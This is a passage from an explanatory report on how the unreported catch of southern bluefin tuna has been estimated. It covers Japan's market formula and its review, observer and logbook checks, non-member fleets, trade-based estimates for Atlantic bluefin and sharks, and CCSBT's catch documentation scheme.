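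Australia had a point about sales outside the markets. In Japan's surveys of traders, the share sold inside the markets was below 85% in every year from 2009, yet Japan still used 85% in its submissions to CCSBT in 2020. Japan had updated the inputs that lowered its estimated catch but not one that would have raised it. It may have kept the 85% figure because traders' answers are hard to convert into the share the formula needs, but doing so weakened the case for treating the updated formula as a neutral check.

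In 2020 Japan told CCSBT that its updated calculations showed no clear signal of overcatch. It acknowledged that some inputs, including the rate of sales outside the markets, still needed revision, and proposed that the members hire an outside expert chosen by consensus. That proposal led to Clarke's study.

### The general formula and the 2019 estimate

Japanese scientists had condensed the panel's steps into a single formula in 2010. With exports placed at the end, where analysts usually add them, it is:

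**M = (((To + Ya) ÷ p − F − D − I + S) ÷ r) × c + E**

The symbols, with the values that Clarke took from Japan's Case 1 calculation for 2019, are:

| Symbol | Meaning | 2019 value |
|---|---|---|
| M | Japanese-caught southern bluefin sold in Japan or exported in the year, whole weight | the result |
| To | Frozen southern bluefin sold in Tokyo's wholesale markets | 3,882 t |
| Ya | Frozen southern bluefin sold in the Yaizu market | 713 t |
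| p | Share of frozen southern bluefin sales at municipal wholesale markets that takes place in Tokyo and Yaizu | 0.7896 |
| F | Farmed fish: f × (To + Ya) ÷ p | f = 0.208 |
| D | Double-counted fish: d × (To + Ya) ÷ p | d = 0.1182 |
| I | Imported wild fish: i × ((To + Ya) ÷ p − F − D) | i = 0.336 |
| S | Fresh fish from Japanese vessels | 0 |
| r | Share of Japanese-caught fish sold inside the municipal wholesale markets | 0.85 |
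| c | Factor for converting gutted weight to whole weight | 1.15 |
| E | Exports of Japanese-caught fish, whole weight | 181 t |

This version scales up from Tokyo and Yaizu at the start, whereas Phillips and Begg did so near the end. For 2019 the steps are:

1. Tokyo and Yaizu together sold 4,595 tonnes, which implies 5,819 tonnes for all the municipal markets.
2. Removing 1,210 tonnes of farmed fish and 688 tonnes of double counting leaves 3,921 tonnes.
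3. Imports make up 33.6% of that, or 1,318 tonnes, which leaves 2,604 tonnes of Japanese fish.
4. Dividing by 0.85 to include sales outside the markets gives 3,063 tonnes.
5. Multiplying by 1.15 gives 3,523 tonnes of whole fish, and exports bring the total to 3,704.

Clarke's figure is 3,701 tonnes, and the difference is rounding.

As in the 2006 calculation, analysts then have to assign the sales to years of catch. If θ(y, k) is the share of fish sold in year y that vessels had caught k years earlier, the estimated catch C in year t is:

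**C(t) = θ(t, 0) × M(t) + θ(t+1, 1) × M(t+1) + θ(t+2, 2) × M(t+2) + …**

Japan now estimates these shares by reading the tags on auctioned fish. Nearly 30,000 tags from December 2007 to December 2019 show that, on average, 36% of the fish on sale were caught that same year and 57% the year before. Phillips and Begg used 7% and 86%. If the tag-based shares had applied in 2006, and the remaining 7% of fish had all been caught two years earlier, the Case 1 estimate for that year would have been about 900 tonnes higher, which is slightly more than the difference between Case 1 and Case 2.

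### How far the estimate moves

Clarke tested the 2019 calculation by reducing one input at a time by a fifth. The table gives the new estimates and how much each differs from 3,701 tonnes.

| Input reduced by 20% | New estimate (t) | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Tokyo and Yaizu's share of market sales (p) | 4,584 | +24% |
| Share sold inside the markets (r) | 4,584 | +24% |
| Whole-weight factor (c) | 2,999 | −19% |
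| Tokyo sales (To) | 3,108 | −16% |
| Imported share (i) | 4,060 | +10% |
| Farmed share (f) | 3,921 | +6% |
| Double-counted share (d) | 3,827 | +3% |
| Yaizu sales (Ya) | 3,594 | −3% |
| Exports (E) | 3,667 | −1% |

The two shares at the top matter so much because analysts divide by them, so an error in either one scales nearly the whole estimate. Both came from the 2006 panel and had not changed since. The whole-weight factor matters almost as much, but biologists know it fairly well and it should change little over time.

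Double counting has little effect in this test only because the test changes the assumed 12% share by a fifth, or 2.4 percentage points. Nobody knows the true share that precisely. If it were 30%, the 2019 estimate would drop by about 950 tonnes, or 26%.

Several inputs can be wrong at once, so Clarke also ran a Monte Carlo simulation, which repeats the calculation many times with randomly drawn inputs and records the spread of results. Clarke ran it with a "tight" and a "loose" set of ranges. Each range in the table covers 95% of the values drawn.

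| Input | "Tight" range | "Loose" range |
|---|---|---|
| Tokyo and Yaizu's share of market sales (p) | 0.73–0.84 | 0.67–0.88 |
| Share sold inside the markets (r) | 0.70–0.93 | 0.48–0.97 |
| Double-counted share (d) | 0.04–0.30 | 0.01–0.57 |
| Farmed share (f) | 0.24–0.33 | 0.06–0.35 |
| Imported share (i) | 0.32–0.42 | 0.06–0.44 |

The results varied by up to 2,000 tonnes with the tight ranges and up to 5,000 tonnes with the loose ones. Clarke then compared the upper end of each year's results with Japan's reported catch for 2013 to 2019. With the tight ranges, the upper end exceeded the reported catch only in 2014, at 3,679 tonnes against 3,595. With the loose ranges, it exceeded the reported catch every year, often by thousands of tonnes.

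If the tight ranges are right, Japan's reports were consistent with the market data. The loose ranges allow for a large hidden catch but do not show that there was one. Clarke chose both sets as illustrations because there was little evidence on how much the inputs vary. But the tight range for sales inside the markets looks too narrow, because Japan's surveys of traders have produced values well below 0.70.

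### The inputs that nobody could measure

Traders told Clarke that sellers often buy back fish and auction it again, but the panel's allowance for double counting left out these repeat sales. If the panel missed many of them, the formula overstates Japan's catch. The traders could not say what proportion of fish they resell this way or how many of the sales appear in market statistics.

CCSBT's secretariat looked for repeat sales in the tag records from auctions. About 62,000 records had complete tag numbers, and some 3,000 numbers appeared more than once. Most of these repeats were on the same date and were probably clerical errors. Only a few numbers appeared on different dates. This is some evidence against fish returning to auction after long intervals, but little evidence about quick resales, because surveyors read tags at only two of at least 20 Tokyo auctions a month and would usually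 miss a fish that came back within a few days. Sellers may also remove the tag after the first sale.

If repeat sales happen mostly in Tokyo and Yaizu, they also inflate another input, those markets' apparent share of all market sales. Recent statistics from 12 markets put that share at 84–87%, up from the panel's 79%, but nobody can tell how much of the increase comes from repeat sales.

The share of Japanese fish sold inside the markets is just as hard to establish. Japan's surveys put it at 61% for 2020, well below the panel's 85%, but some of the fish they count as outside sales may have already passed through the markets. Clarke thought the true share had clearly fallen since 2006 but found no sound way to choose a new value.

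Using 61% in the 2019 calculation raises the estimate from about 3,700 to about 5,090 tonnes. The table below starts with that change and adds others cumulatively. The results illustrate how much the calculation depends on its inputs and are not estimates of Japan's catch.

| Inputs for 2019 | Estimate (t) |
|---|---|
| Japan's Case 1 inputs | 3,700 |
| Share sold inside the markets lowered from 85% to 61% | 5,090 |
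| Imported share also lowered from 33.6% to 24.6% | 5,750 |
| Tokyo and Yaizu's share also raised from 79% to 86% | 5,300 |
| Double-counted share also raised from 12% to 30% | 3,920 |

The import share is lower because Japan corrected it in 2022. Its surveyors had inadvertently included fresh fish in the Tokyo sample since 2018, which made imports look more common among frozen fish than they were. The 86% comes from the recent market statistics, and 30% is the top of Clarke's tight range for double counting. The estimate rises by more than 2,000 tonnes along the way, but after all four defensible changes it is within about 200 tonnes of where it started. An analyst who stopped after the second change would report a very different catch.

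### Why the residual turned negative

Japan's Case 1 residuals run from +3,761 tonnes in 2004 to −2,300 tonnes in 2019. In 2019, then, vessels reported 2,300 tonnes more than analysts could account for from market sales. It is much more likely that the formula's inputs were wrong than that vessels reported tuna they hadn't caught, since a false report would use up quota without giving the crew any fish to sell.

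One cause is that traders were moving their business away from the municipal markets. In 2010, sales at Tokyo and Yaizu equalled 94% of the wild southern bluefin that catch documents showed entering Japan. By 2020 the figure was 55%. Some of the fall in 2020 may reflect weak restaurant demand during the pandemic, when traders seem to have kept more fish in storage, but the figure was already down to 62% in 2019. Analysts who kept assuming that 85% of Japanese fish passed through the markets would miss more of the catch each year.

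Japan had also greatly increased the deductions for farmed and imported fish. Phillips and Begg's calculation for 2006 counted 77% of the weight sold in the two markets as Japanese fish, while the 2019 calculation counted only 45%. Japan had good evidence for larger deductions, but by 2019 the sampling error had made the import deduction too large. Correcting it would raise the estimate by roughly 500 tonnes, and using 61% for the share sold inside the markets would add about 1,390 tonnes. If sales estimates for neighbouring years rose by similar amounts, these two changes would remove most of the negative residual.

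Japan saw no evidence of underreporting in the series and attributed the residuals to inputs that nobody had updated. That reading is fair but not very reassuring, because if the estimate is 2,300 tonnes too low when vessels report honestly, they could underreport by about 2,300 tonnes before the residual rose above zero.

### Why the review advised dropping the formula

CCSBT had hired Clarke to update the formula. The original plan was to combine the most uncertain inputs into one, the proportion of Japanese fish that pass through Tokyo and Yaizu, and to ask at least ten traders and market officials for its likely range. The traders resisted, saying they understood their own businesses but not the trade as a whole.

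Without their estimates, Clarke could have chosen ranges by judgement, such as 10% either side of the current values. The review rejected this because anyone could then get the result they wanted by changing the inputs. Repeating the panel's fieldwork might not have settled the matter either, because double counting affects several inputs at once and members could still have disagreed about how to separate the effects.

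Other ways of checking catches had also improved. In 2006 Japan inspected only about 20% of southern bluefin landings, and CCSBT's trade records did not cover fish that Japanese vessels landed at home. The panel used auction data because it had no good way of checking fish nearer to the vessel. By 2022 catch documents covered domestic landings and Japan had much stricter port inspections. Clarke considered both sounder checks than the formula, and advised CCSBT to stop using the formula for Japan and not to extend it to other members.

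The secretariat's current comparisons, as in CCSBT (2024), largely follow Japan's proposal in CCSBT (2023) and do not estimate the catch.

### Whether the 2006 finding still stands

Clarke's criticisms apply most strongly to recent years, when much of the trade had left the markets that publish statistics. In the period the 2006 panel studied, most frozen wild southern bluefin still passed through those markets. The panel was also looking for a much larger discrepancy, often as large as the reported catch. According to Japan's 2020 submission to CCSBT, an expert who reviewed the method in 2019 thought that even a revised version might reliably detect only a large overcatch.

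Some possible errors could not explain a gap of that size. If every Japanese fish had gone through Tokyo or Yaizu, analysts would have had no reason to scale up their figures, and the estimated catch would fall by about a third. An estimate that had been twice the reported catch would still be a third above it. An error in the other direction would widen the gap, as Polacheck and Davies warned.

Repeat sales could explain more, but to halve the estimated catch through double counting alone, they would have to make up more than half of the weight sold, compared with about 12% in Case 1. Nothing the traders told Clarke establishes a rate that high.

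A combination of smaller errors is harder to dismiss. Suppose repeats made up 30% of sales, farmed fish 10% and imports 20% of the remainder. A catch that the panel's inputs put at twice the reported amount would then be only about 23% above it. For a reported catch of 6,000 tonnes, the missing catch would be about 1,400 tonnes a year instead of 6,000. Imports and farmed fish may also have become more common in the markets during the 1990s, so this kind of error is possible even though the gap opened only after 1989. But Japan's share of the trade was probably larger before 2006 than after its allocation was halved, so it is risky to apply the high import shares of later years to the earlier period.

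The review therefore does not overturn the conclusion that Japan's markets sold far more southern bluefin than the official figures could explain, and Japan's admission that it exceeded its allocation by 1,790 tonnes in 2005 supports that conclusion. The total of 178,000 tonnes is much less certain, and its true margin of error is wider than the difference between Case 1 and Case 2. The residual for the 2006 season is even less certain, because Japan's figures for farmed and imported fish nearly eliminate it.

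## What observers, logbooks and fishing effort showed about who caught the tuna

The market figures gave an estimate of the missing catch but did not show which vessels had caught it. Polacheck and Davies knew of no reports of substantial fishing in the main southern bluefin grounds by vessels from outside CCSBT's current membership, though such vessels may have caught some of the missing fish. They therefore used Japanese logbooks, observer data and season dates to examine how Japan's longliners could have caught so much fish without declaring it.

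They considered three explanations, each of which implies a different kind of false logbook entry.

| Explanation | What is false in the logbook | Where to look for evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Crews fished legally for southern bluefin but declared only part of the catch | Number of fish per hook | Catch rates with observers aboard |
| Crews fished in closed areas or outside the season | Position, and usually species | Fishing time available outside the season |
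| Crews fished on grounds that were always open but logged southern bluefin as another tuna | Species | Effort in open areas where southern bluefin live |

The explanations can overlap. A crew with a large undeclared catch of southern bluefin had a reason to log some of it as bigeye, a tropical tuna, because a hold containing far more fish than the logbook lists is easier to detect than a wrong species name. Frozen bigeye and southern bluefin are hard to tell apart once the crew have removed the gills and guts.

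### Catch rates with observers aboard

If crews had hidden the fish while fishing legally, their true catch rates in some years would have been two to three times the rates in their logbooks. Observers keep their own count of the catch, so a difference that large should be easy to see.

Australian observers worked on Japanese vessels in Australian waters from 1979 to 1997, and New Zealand observers did so in New Zealand waters from 1990 to 2006. Observers from Australia, New Zealand and Japan also covered the high seas from 1991 to 1994. Polacheck and Davies compared catch rates, in fish per thousand hooks, for the same month and the same five-degree square of ocean. Vessels with observers tended to report slightly higher rates than the observers did, and about the same rates as vessels without observers.

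In the later years, nearly every vessel in New Zealand's waters carried an observer, so there was no unobserved group to compare them with. But the catch rates observers recorded there were similar to or lower than those the Japanese fleet reported from nearby waters and from the southern bluefin grounds in general.

These results are strong evidence against the simplest explanation, that crews routinely wrote down only a third or half of the fish on each line. They are weaker evidence about later years on the high seas, because the joint programme ended in 1994 and the market gap continued until 2005.

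Crews may also fish differently when an observer is aboard. If a captain sets the line in a poor spot or at the wrong depth, the observer records a low but accurate count. Vessels without observers could then underreport their catches to the same level, and the two sets of records would agree. Choosing vessels at random is also hard, and a working group of the Atlantic tuna commission still notes this problem for observers on high-seas fleets (ICCAT, 2026).

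Polacheck and Davies thought crews were unlikely to have fished badly on purpose in coastal waters. In Australia, observer coverage was usually at least 20%, and inspectors checked the vessels' freezers before and after fishing, so they would have noticed catches two or three times the declared amount. In New Zealand, crews would have had to fish badly on almost every trip. Japanese vessels also paid for access to both countries' waters, which would have made little sense if catch rates on the high seas were far higher. None of this evidence shows how observed crews behaved on the high seas.

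### Fishing outside the season and in Area 2

Japan's authorised vessels had plenty of time to fish outside the official season. Polacheck and Davies multiplied the number of vessels by the days each ground was open, and found that no more than 36% of the available vessel-days in any year fell within the season. For seven of the years they had to assume how many vessels went to each ground, but modest errors in those numbers would still leave more than half of the vessel-days outside the season. The 1996 surveillance flight had shown that some crews fished on closed grounds.

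Crews could also have caught southern bluefin without entering a closed area. Area 2, one of CCSBT's statistical areas, is in the eastern Indian Ocean, just north of one of the main southern bluefin grounds. Adult fish gather there before they spawn. In some years of the early 1960s, Japanese vessels took more than three-quarters of their reported southern bluefin catch in Area 2. In 1971, the industry voluntarily closed much of Area 2 from December to March to protect the spawning fish, but Japan's government never formally closed it to tuna longliners.

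After 1971, vessels reported low catch rates of southern bluefin in Area 2. Yet the number of hooks they reported setting there rose sharply after 1989, when the catch limit began to restrict the fleet. Vessels may have gone there to catch bigeye once the southern bluefin season closed. They may also have caught southern bluefin there and logged it as bigeye, or fished on a closed ground and given Area 2 as their position. Any of these would produce the same rise in reported effort.

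The reported catch rate in Area 2 rose in 2005, the season when Japan admitted exceeding its allocation. The increase is consistent with crews starting to log their southern bluefin honestly, and could account for some of the 686 tonnes that Japan's figures for that year did not assign to a regulated ground, but a single year is weak evidence.

### How many days the missing catch would take

Polacheck and Davies also checked whether the fleet had enough fishing time to catch the missing tuna. They assumed that a vessel sets one line a day with 3,000 hooks, which gives:

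**days per vessel = catch ÷ (fish per hook × 3,000 × average weight × number of vessels)**

The table applies this to 11,000 tonnes, the average yearly overcatch from 1994 to 2005 in the market estimates. The assumed fleet is 200 vessels, close to the average number that fished for southern bluefin in those years, and the assumed weight is 53 kilograms per fish, the recent Japanese average. The catch rates are illustrative. The last column adds a reported catch of 6,065 tonnes, equal to Japan's allocation.

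| Fish per 1,000 hooks | Catch per day (kg) | Fleet's sets for the missing catch | Days per vessel, missing catch | Days per vessel, missing and reported catch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 318 | 34,600 | 173 | 268 |
| 4 | 636 | 17,300 | 86 | 134 |
| 8 | 1,272 | 8,600 | 43 | 67 |

The season lasted at most 36% of the year, or about 131 days, leaving at least 234 days outside it. Vessels could have caught the missing fish in that time at all three catch rates. At the lowest rate, however, they would have spent 268 days a year catching southern bluefin, with little time left for travel, port calls or the tropical tuna fishing they reported. At four fish per thousand hooks, they would have needed only 86 days outside the season to catch the missing fish.

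Polacheck and Davies ran their own version of the calculation with three catch rates: the fleet's average for southern bluefin, the highest average among the main grounds, and the average in the best fifth of squares and months. At each rate, the effort that vessels reported in Area 2 could account for all or a large part of the missing catch. The explanation is therefore possible but unconfirmed, since the same hooks could have been catching bigeye, as recorded in the logbooks. In 2012, Polacheck similarly called it plausible that crews had misreported the species, the location or both.

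### What false logbooks do to a stock assessment

Scientists cannot count tuna directly, so they often rely on *catch per unit effort* (CPUE), the number or weight of fish caught for a given amount of fishing. For longliners the usual unit is a thousand hooks. The basic assumption is:

**CPUE = q × N**

Here N is the number of fish in the stock and q, the catchability, is the share of the stock that one unit of effort catches. If q stays the same and CPUE halves, the stock has halved. But q varies with place and season, so scientists first use a statistical model to adjust CPUE for both.

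Suppose a fleet sets a million hooks and catches 3,000 fish but logs only 2,000. Its catch per unit effort (CPUE) appears to be 2 fish per thousand hooks instead of 3. If crews left out the same share every year, an abundance index based on CPUE would be too low but would still show the right trend. If they started underreporting when a quota began to limit their catch and stopped when inspections improved, the index would fall by a third and later rise by half, even if the stock hadn't changed.

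If a crew leaves out whole days of fishing, the logged CPUE can be correct, but the reported total catch is too low, which lowers the estimate of the stock. CCSBT's *Southern Bluefin Tuna Data* warns that its published catch figures still do not include estimates of the unreported catch.

Logging southern bluefin as bigeye also makes the data on tropical stocks wrong. In every year from 1983 to 2004, at least 27% of Japan's high-seas longliners fished the southern bluefin grounds, and many spent much of the rest of the year fishing for tropical tunas. Polacheck and Davies noted that the missing southern bluefin was small compared with total catches of bigeye and yellowfin. They were more worried about fishing logged in the wrong place, which could have been a significant part of Japan's worldwide longline effort.

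To correct their catch-rate index, CCSBT's scientists had to decide what share of the missing catch came from hooks already counted in it. They considered 25–75% the most realistic range. With the tonnages used above, and if Japanese vessels caught all the missing fish, the true catch rate would be about 1.45 times the logged rate at 25% and about 2.4 times at 75%. The scientists rejected 100% because it implied catch rates like those of the 1970s, which most other evidence about the stock contradicted. They thought 0% was unlikely but could not rule it out.

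The upper half of that range is hard to reconcile with the observer data, which showed no sign that logged rates were less than half the true rates. The scientists did not have enough data or time to settle the question. *Evaluation of exceptional circumstances* (Preece, Davies and Hillary, 2025) still listed the effect of the 1989–2005 catches on CPUE among the unresolved uncertainties.

Japanese CPUE still strongly influences catch limits. The 2024 index was the highest since the series began in 1969, and Preece and colleagues identified it as the main reason for the recommended increase in the limit for 2027 to 2029. They advised a further review, partly because the fleet now fishes in fewer places and the model predicts high catch rates in squares where nobody fished. In 2026 CCSBT's scientists judged that the 2025 value was outside the conditions for which they had tested the procedure,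 but they kept their advice because the trend was upward and the risk to the stock was low.

The scientists now have evidence that does not depend on logbooks. They estimate the number of adults by using DNA to find parents, offspring and half-siblings among sampled fish. They estimate the number of young fish by taking tissue from two-year-olds, releasing them, and looking for the same DNA in later catches. CCSBT cut funding for the young-fish programme in 2024. The 2026 assessment, which uses several kinds of data, put the stock's reproductive capacity at 28% of its level before fishing, up from 23% in 2023.

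### Estimating the catch of fleets that report nothing

Fleets from outside CCSBT also catch southern bluefin, but there is almost no reported catch to check. The only non-member catch in ICCAT's figures for 2023 was 3 tonnes from Brazil, and CCSBT's *Potential Non-Member Fishing Activity* (2025) concludes that this was probably Atlantic bluefin recorded under the wrong name. But the other tuna commissions collect data on where these fleets fish and how many hooks they set.

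Edwards and Hoyle (2023), in *Estimates of unreported SBT catch by CCSBT non-cooperating non-member states*, used that effort to estimate the catch:

1. They collected CCSBT members' catches and hooks by month and five-degree square, and converted Japanese catches recorded as numbers of fish into weights.
2. They added sets that members had reported to other commissions but not to CCSBT, usually because the sets caught no southern bluefin. Leaving these out would make catch rates too high.
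3. They fitted a model that predicts the chance of catching any southern bluefin and the likely weight if there is a catch, given the place, time and fleet.
4. They multiplied the predicted catch rates by the non-members' hooks in each square and month, and added up the results.

Nobody knows whether the non-member crews are trying to catch southern bluefin, so Edwards and Hoyle ran the last step twice, once assuming the vessels fished like Taiwan's, which mostly catch the species by accident, and once assuming they fished like Japan's, which target it.

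| Year | Non-member effort (million hooks) | Catch at Taiwanese rates (t) | Catch at Japanese rates (t) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2007 | 29.0 | 51 | 126 |
| 2010 | 53.4 | 111 | 271 |
| 2015 | 48.0 | 133 | 326 |
| 2018 | 57.8 | 645 | 1,511 |
| 2019 | 57.1 | 488 | 1,155 |
| 2020 | 64.9 | 482 | 1,160 |

From 2010 to 2020, fishing effort rose by about a fifth, but the estimated catch more than quadrupled. Non-members had moved much of their fishing to the Indian Ocean, and members' catch rates had risen in several southern areas. Chinese vessels accounted for 355 to 836 tonnes of the 2020 estimate.

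The two columns allow for uncertainty about how crews fish but not for errors in the effort data or the model, so they are not firm limits. ICCAT's public data leave out squares where fewer than three vessels fished, and Edwards and Hoyle counted only places where CCSBT members had fished in the same quarter. The method also depends on members keeping honest logbooks. If members underreport their catch rates, the estimates for non-members will also be too low. Edwards and Hoyle started with 2007 because they considered the earlier catch data unreliable.

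The 2020 estimate equals about 2–6% of the current total allowable catch, and Preece and colleagues found it was within the range that CCSBT's procedure for setting limits can tolerate. But the fishing has continued, and tracking data showed more than 35 non-member longliners, most of them Chinese, near the main southern bluefin grounds between March and August 2025. Carrier ships that appeared to collect their fish went straight to ports in China, so CCSBT members had little chance to inspect the catch.

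### How the observer check could pass

A fleet's catch is its catch rate multiplied by its effort. The observer comparison tested the rate on days when crews reported fishing for southern bluefin, but not whether the logbooks listed every day they fished for it.

A hypothetical vessel fishes for 100 days in the season, catches 12 southern bluefin a day and logs all 1,200. It then fishes a closed ground for another 86 days, catches southern bluefin at the same rate and logs these 1,032 fish as bigeye from Area 2. An observer aboard only during the season would find that the logbook matched the catch exactly, although the vessel caught 86% more southern bluefin in total than it declared. Putting observers on every vessel during the season would still miss the later catch.

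Even with observers on every authorised vessel, much of the catch can be missed if other vessels fish illegally. Polacheck and Davies give the example of the Antarctic toothfish fishery, where every legal vessel carries an observer but illegal vessels initially took substantial catches with little scientific monitoring.

Observers now see a larger share of Japan's catch than they did in 2005, which makes the logged catch rates more trustworthy. But port inspections are a more direct check for fish from undeclared trips, because an inspector can spot an untagged fish without knowing where or when the crew caught it. The auction data had the same advantage, since the markets weighed the fish whatever the logbook recorded.

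## Customs records and catch documents

Customs officers record the weight of declared fish that cross a border and, like auctioneers, have no fishing quota to stay within. Their statistics cover whole countries rather than a few markets. Analysts have used these statistics to estimate catches of Atlantic bluefin tuna, and a similar study estimated shark catches from the fin trade. CCSBT now compares customs figures with its own catch documents.

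### How traded weight becomes an estimate of catch

An analyst starts by matching each country's reported exports with the imports its trading partners report, so that every shipment counts once. The analyst then removes re-exports, because if Spain sells a tonne of tuna to France and France sells it on to Japan, the export statistics contain two tonnes. Finally, the analyst converts fillets and gutted fish to whole weight and adds the fish eaten in the country that caught it.

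Mediterranean bluefin needs one more adjustment. Most boats there catch the tuna alive in purse seines, large nets that close around a school, and companies fatten them in pens, as in Australia, so the analyst has to subtract the growth:

**catch = (traded weight × c ÷ g) + domestic use**

Here c converts product weight to whole weight, and g is the weight at harvest divided by the weight at capture. Suppose a country exports 1,000 tonnes of fattened tuna and consumes another 100 tonnes, measured by weight at capture. If c is 1.45 and g is 1.2, its boats caught about 1,308 tonnes. Changing c to 1.4 or 1.5 changes the estimate to 1,267 or 1,350 tonnes.

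Some products are much harder to convert to whole-fish weight. Belly meat is the most valuable part of a bluefin, and the standard factor treats each kilogram of it as 10.28 kilograms of whole fish. That works if traders export only the belly. But a 100-kilogram tuna yields roughly 10 kilograms of belly and 50 kilograms of other fillets. If traders export both, the belly converts to about 100 kilograms and the fillets, at a factor of 1.67, to another 84, so the fish is counted at nearly twice its actual weight.

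### Atlantic bluefin: the 2006 study

WWF's *The plunder of bluefin tuna in the Mediterranean and East Atlantic* (2006) applied this approach to catches in 2004 and 2005. ICCAT, the commission that manages Atlantic tunas, had limited the catch of the eastern stock to 32,000 tonnes a year. WWF's consultants collected trade figures from European, Japanese, American and Korean agencies. They left out trade in live fish inside the Mediterranean, because the same tuna would be counted again after slaughter. When they could not tell which conversion factor applied, they used the lower one, and in most calculations they counted belly meat as if it were whole fish.

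Mediterranean fishing countries reported exporting 40,863 tonnes of bluefin products in 2004. The consultants did not know what share of this came from pens, so they tried values from 60% to 80%. Converting the exports to catch gave between 44,350 and 46,462 tonnes. Japan's longliners caught another 3,020 tonnes, which brought the total to at least 47,370 tonnes, or 48% above the limit. The same method gave 41,446 to 43,277 tonnes for 2005.

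The consultants also made estimates from fishing records, farm production and the movements of refrigerated ships. Taking all the approaches together, they settled on about 45,000 tonnes a year, 40% over the limit.

The weakest step was an assumption about re-exports, which the consultants based on little more than intuition. They assumed that re-exports between Mediterranean countries were no larger than the amount eaten in those countries, which the export figures leave out. The two errors would then cancel or make the estimate too low.

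One of their findings does not depend on such an assumption. France's catch for 2004 was 9,458 tonnes in the European Union's statistics, which is 3,225 tonnes above the French quota, but 7,030 tonnes in the report to ICCAT. Both catch figures are official and cover the same fleet, so neither conversion factors nor fattening can explain the difference.

### Atlantic bluefin after the quota cuts

ICCAT's scientists accept that catches were well above the quota before 2007, but they disagreed with environmental groups about later catches. ICCAT tightened surveillance, introduced catch documents and cut the quota to less than 13,000 tonnes by 2011. Its scientists concluded that catches above the quota had become negligible. But Pew Charitable Trusts' *Mind the Gap* (2011) estimated that the amount of bluefin traded internationally exceeded the quota by 31% in 2008 and 141% in 2010.

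Gagern, van den Bergh and Sumaila (2013), in *Trade-Based Estimation of Bluefin Tuna Catches in the Eastern Atlantic and Mediterranean*, revised that work with money from Pew, which had no role in the analysis. They used trade data from 25 countries and made several improvements:

1. They added up trade by quarter instead of by year, which let them assign fish to fishing seasons more accurately. They attributed sales from January to June to the previous year's catch, and moved Croatian exports back another two years because Croatian farms keep small tuna for longer.
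2. They based the whole-weight factor on Japanese customs data. Frozen fillets made up 65% of Japan's imports by weight, and the other 35% was fish whose form the data did not specify. Treating that remainder as whole fish gives an average factor of 1.43, and treating it as fully dressed fish gives 1.52. They used 1.45.
3. They replaced the import figures of Spain, France and Italy with an estimate of what the European fishing countries ate, set at 10% of the amount going to Japan, the United States and South Korea. This removed the circular trade between the three countries. The 10% came from news articles, statements by campaign groups and five anonymous interviews.
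4. They divided the weight of fattened fish by 1.2, or by 3 for Croatian fish, and added recreational catches.

The paper concludes that the catch exceeded the quota by 57% between 2008 and 2011. Its abstract gives 44% for 2005–2011, but a later passage applies that figure only to 2005–2007.

To test the result, they tried three values for each of four uncertain inputs, and three ways of handling trades for which the exporter and importer reported different weights. The handling of these conflicts affected the result far more than conversion factors and growth rates did.

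| Rule for conflicting figures | Excess over quota, 2008–2011, all combinations | Excess with the preferred values for other inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Use the larger figure | 46% to 84% | 56% |
| Use the average | 2% to 29% | 9% |
| Use import figures only | −11% to 11% | −5% |

Gagern and colleagues chose the larger figure because both sides have reasons to underreport. An exporter may want to hide catches above the quota, and an importer may want to avoid tariffs or sell fish on the black market. But this rule can overcount fish even when both sides report honestly. Suppose Spain ships 500 tonnes to Japan over two quarters and records 300 tonnes in the first and 200 in the second. If 100 tonnes are at sea when the first quarter ends, Japan records 200 and then 300. Taking the larger figure for each quarter gives 600 tonnes.

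Gagern and colleagues acknowledged this bias and said that quarterly totals reduce it. They also named errors that could instead make their estimate too low. They had excluded exports from Panama because much of that trade probably involved other bluefin. However, WWF had reported that 18,704 tonnes passed through Panama between 2000 and 2010 without reaching ICCAT's records. Some bluefin is also traded as other species, and in May 2012 investigators found 40 tonnes that had been sent from Italy to Spain labelled as yellowfin.

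These points make it doubtful that the excess was zero, but they do not establish that it was 57%. According to the study, only a set of "highly questionable assumptions" would remove the excess, including domestic consumption as low as 10% and the highest growth rates. Yet the study's own preferred scenario uses the 10% figure and the highest Croatian growth rate. There is no excess if import data alone are used and the other preferred values are kept. An analyst who suspects only the exporters would have reason to use import data alone.

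Figures for single years are even less reliable, because farms can hold live fish. The estimated catch fell in 2009 and rose sharply in 2010. An industry representative told Gagern and colleagues that farms had kept tuna in their pens in 2009 while prices were low. Sales from those pens could also explain part of the 141% that Pew found for 2010.

Pew Charitable Trusts' *Illegal Bluefin* (2012) warned that ignoring the excess would seriously endanger the stock's recovery by 2022. ICCAT has since raised the eastern catch limit by 19.3% for 2026 to 2028, which suggests the stock is in much better condition. But this improvement is weak evidence about the earlier catches, because a stock can recover despite some overcatch if enough young fish survive.

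### Shark fins in Hong Kong

Shark catches are harder to count than tuna catches because crews often keep the fins and throw the rest overboard. Many countries also report sharks without naming the species, or do not report them at all. Shelley Clarke, who later reviewed the market formula for CCSBT, worked with McAllister and others to estimate shark catches from trade records instead in *Global Estimates of Shark Catches Using Trade Records from Commercial Markets* (2006).

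Researchers started with records from shark fin auctions in Hong Kong, then the centre of the world trade. Traders there sort fins into categories with Chinese names, and DNA tests showed which species each category contained. The researchers used the size of the fins to estimate the number and weight of the sharks, then scaled up from the auctions to Hong Kong's imports and then to the world trade. They used Bayesian statistics to carry the uncertainty at each step through to the final result.

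The central estimate was that the fin trade used 38 million sharks a year, with a range of 26 to 73 million. By weight, it was 1.7 million tonnes, with a range of 1.21 to 2.29 million. This was three to four times the shark catch in FAO's database, and even the bottom of the range was about twice FAO's figure.

The range is wide because the researchers had to infer so much from a small part of each animal. But the gap is larger than the range, which was not true of Atlantic bluefin after 2008. The trade figures leave out sharks whose fins nobody sold, so the true number killed was probably higher. The study could not show who had failed to report the sharks, and some may be in national statistics under general headings such as mixed fish.

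### How CCSBT's catch documents work

Customs data can reveal that fish are missing from the official figures, but they rarely identify the vessel. CCSBT's catch documentation scheme, which replaced a narrower system in 2010, was designed to keep fish linked to the vessel that caught them.

The scheme has two main records. A tagging form lists every fish by tag number, with its weight, product type and where the vessel or farm obtained it. A monitoring form covers the whole consignment, and officials and traders add to it as the fish are landed, exported and imported. CCSBT's secretariat receives copies and can compare them with national catch reports. Members' forms listed 629,990 tagged fish in 2024.

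To sell an undocumented tuna, a trader therefore has to get a tag and an entry on a form, or find a buyer who asks for neither. A false entry may also conflict with a later record. For example, a crew can record 40 kilograms for a 50-kilogram fish, but the fish will sell at market as 50 kilograms with the same tag.

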